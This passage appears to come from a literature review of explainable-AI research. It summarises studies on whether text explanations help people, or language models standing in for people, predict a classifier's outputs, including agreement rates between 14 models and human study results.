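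*Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery* (2025) measured how well people predicted a classifier's output. Without explanations, they were right 81% of the time for beer reviews and 71% for news articles. Explanations based on broader concepts rather than single words significantly improved their accuracy. However, people could see the explanations while predicting. Arora and colleagues had removed theirs before this step because an explanation can reveal the answer without teaching people how the classifier works.

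*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) also measured prediction, using a language model in place of a person, and found that pointing out the most important sentence helped more than pointing out the most important token. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley, 2026) tested whether such substitutes are reliable by giving 14 language models adapted versions of five studies with people. In one of these studies, 70 healthcare professionals had used three kinds of explanation to improve a classifier's training data. Twelve of the language models ranked the explanations in ways that tended to agree with the human results, but the agreement was statistically clear for only five.
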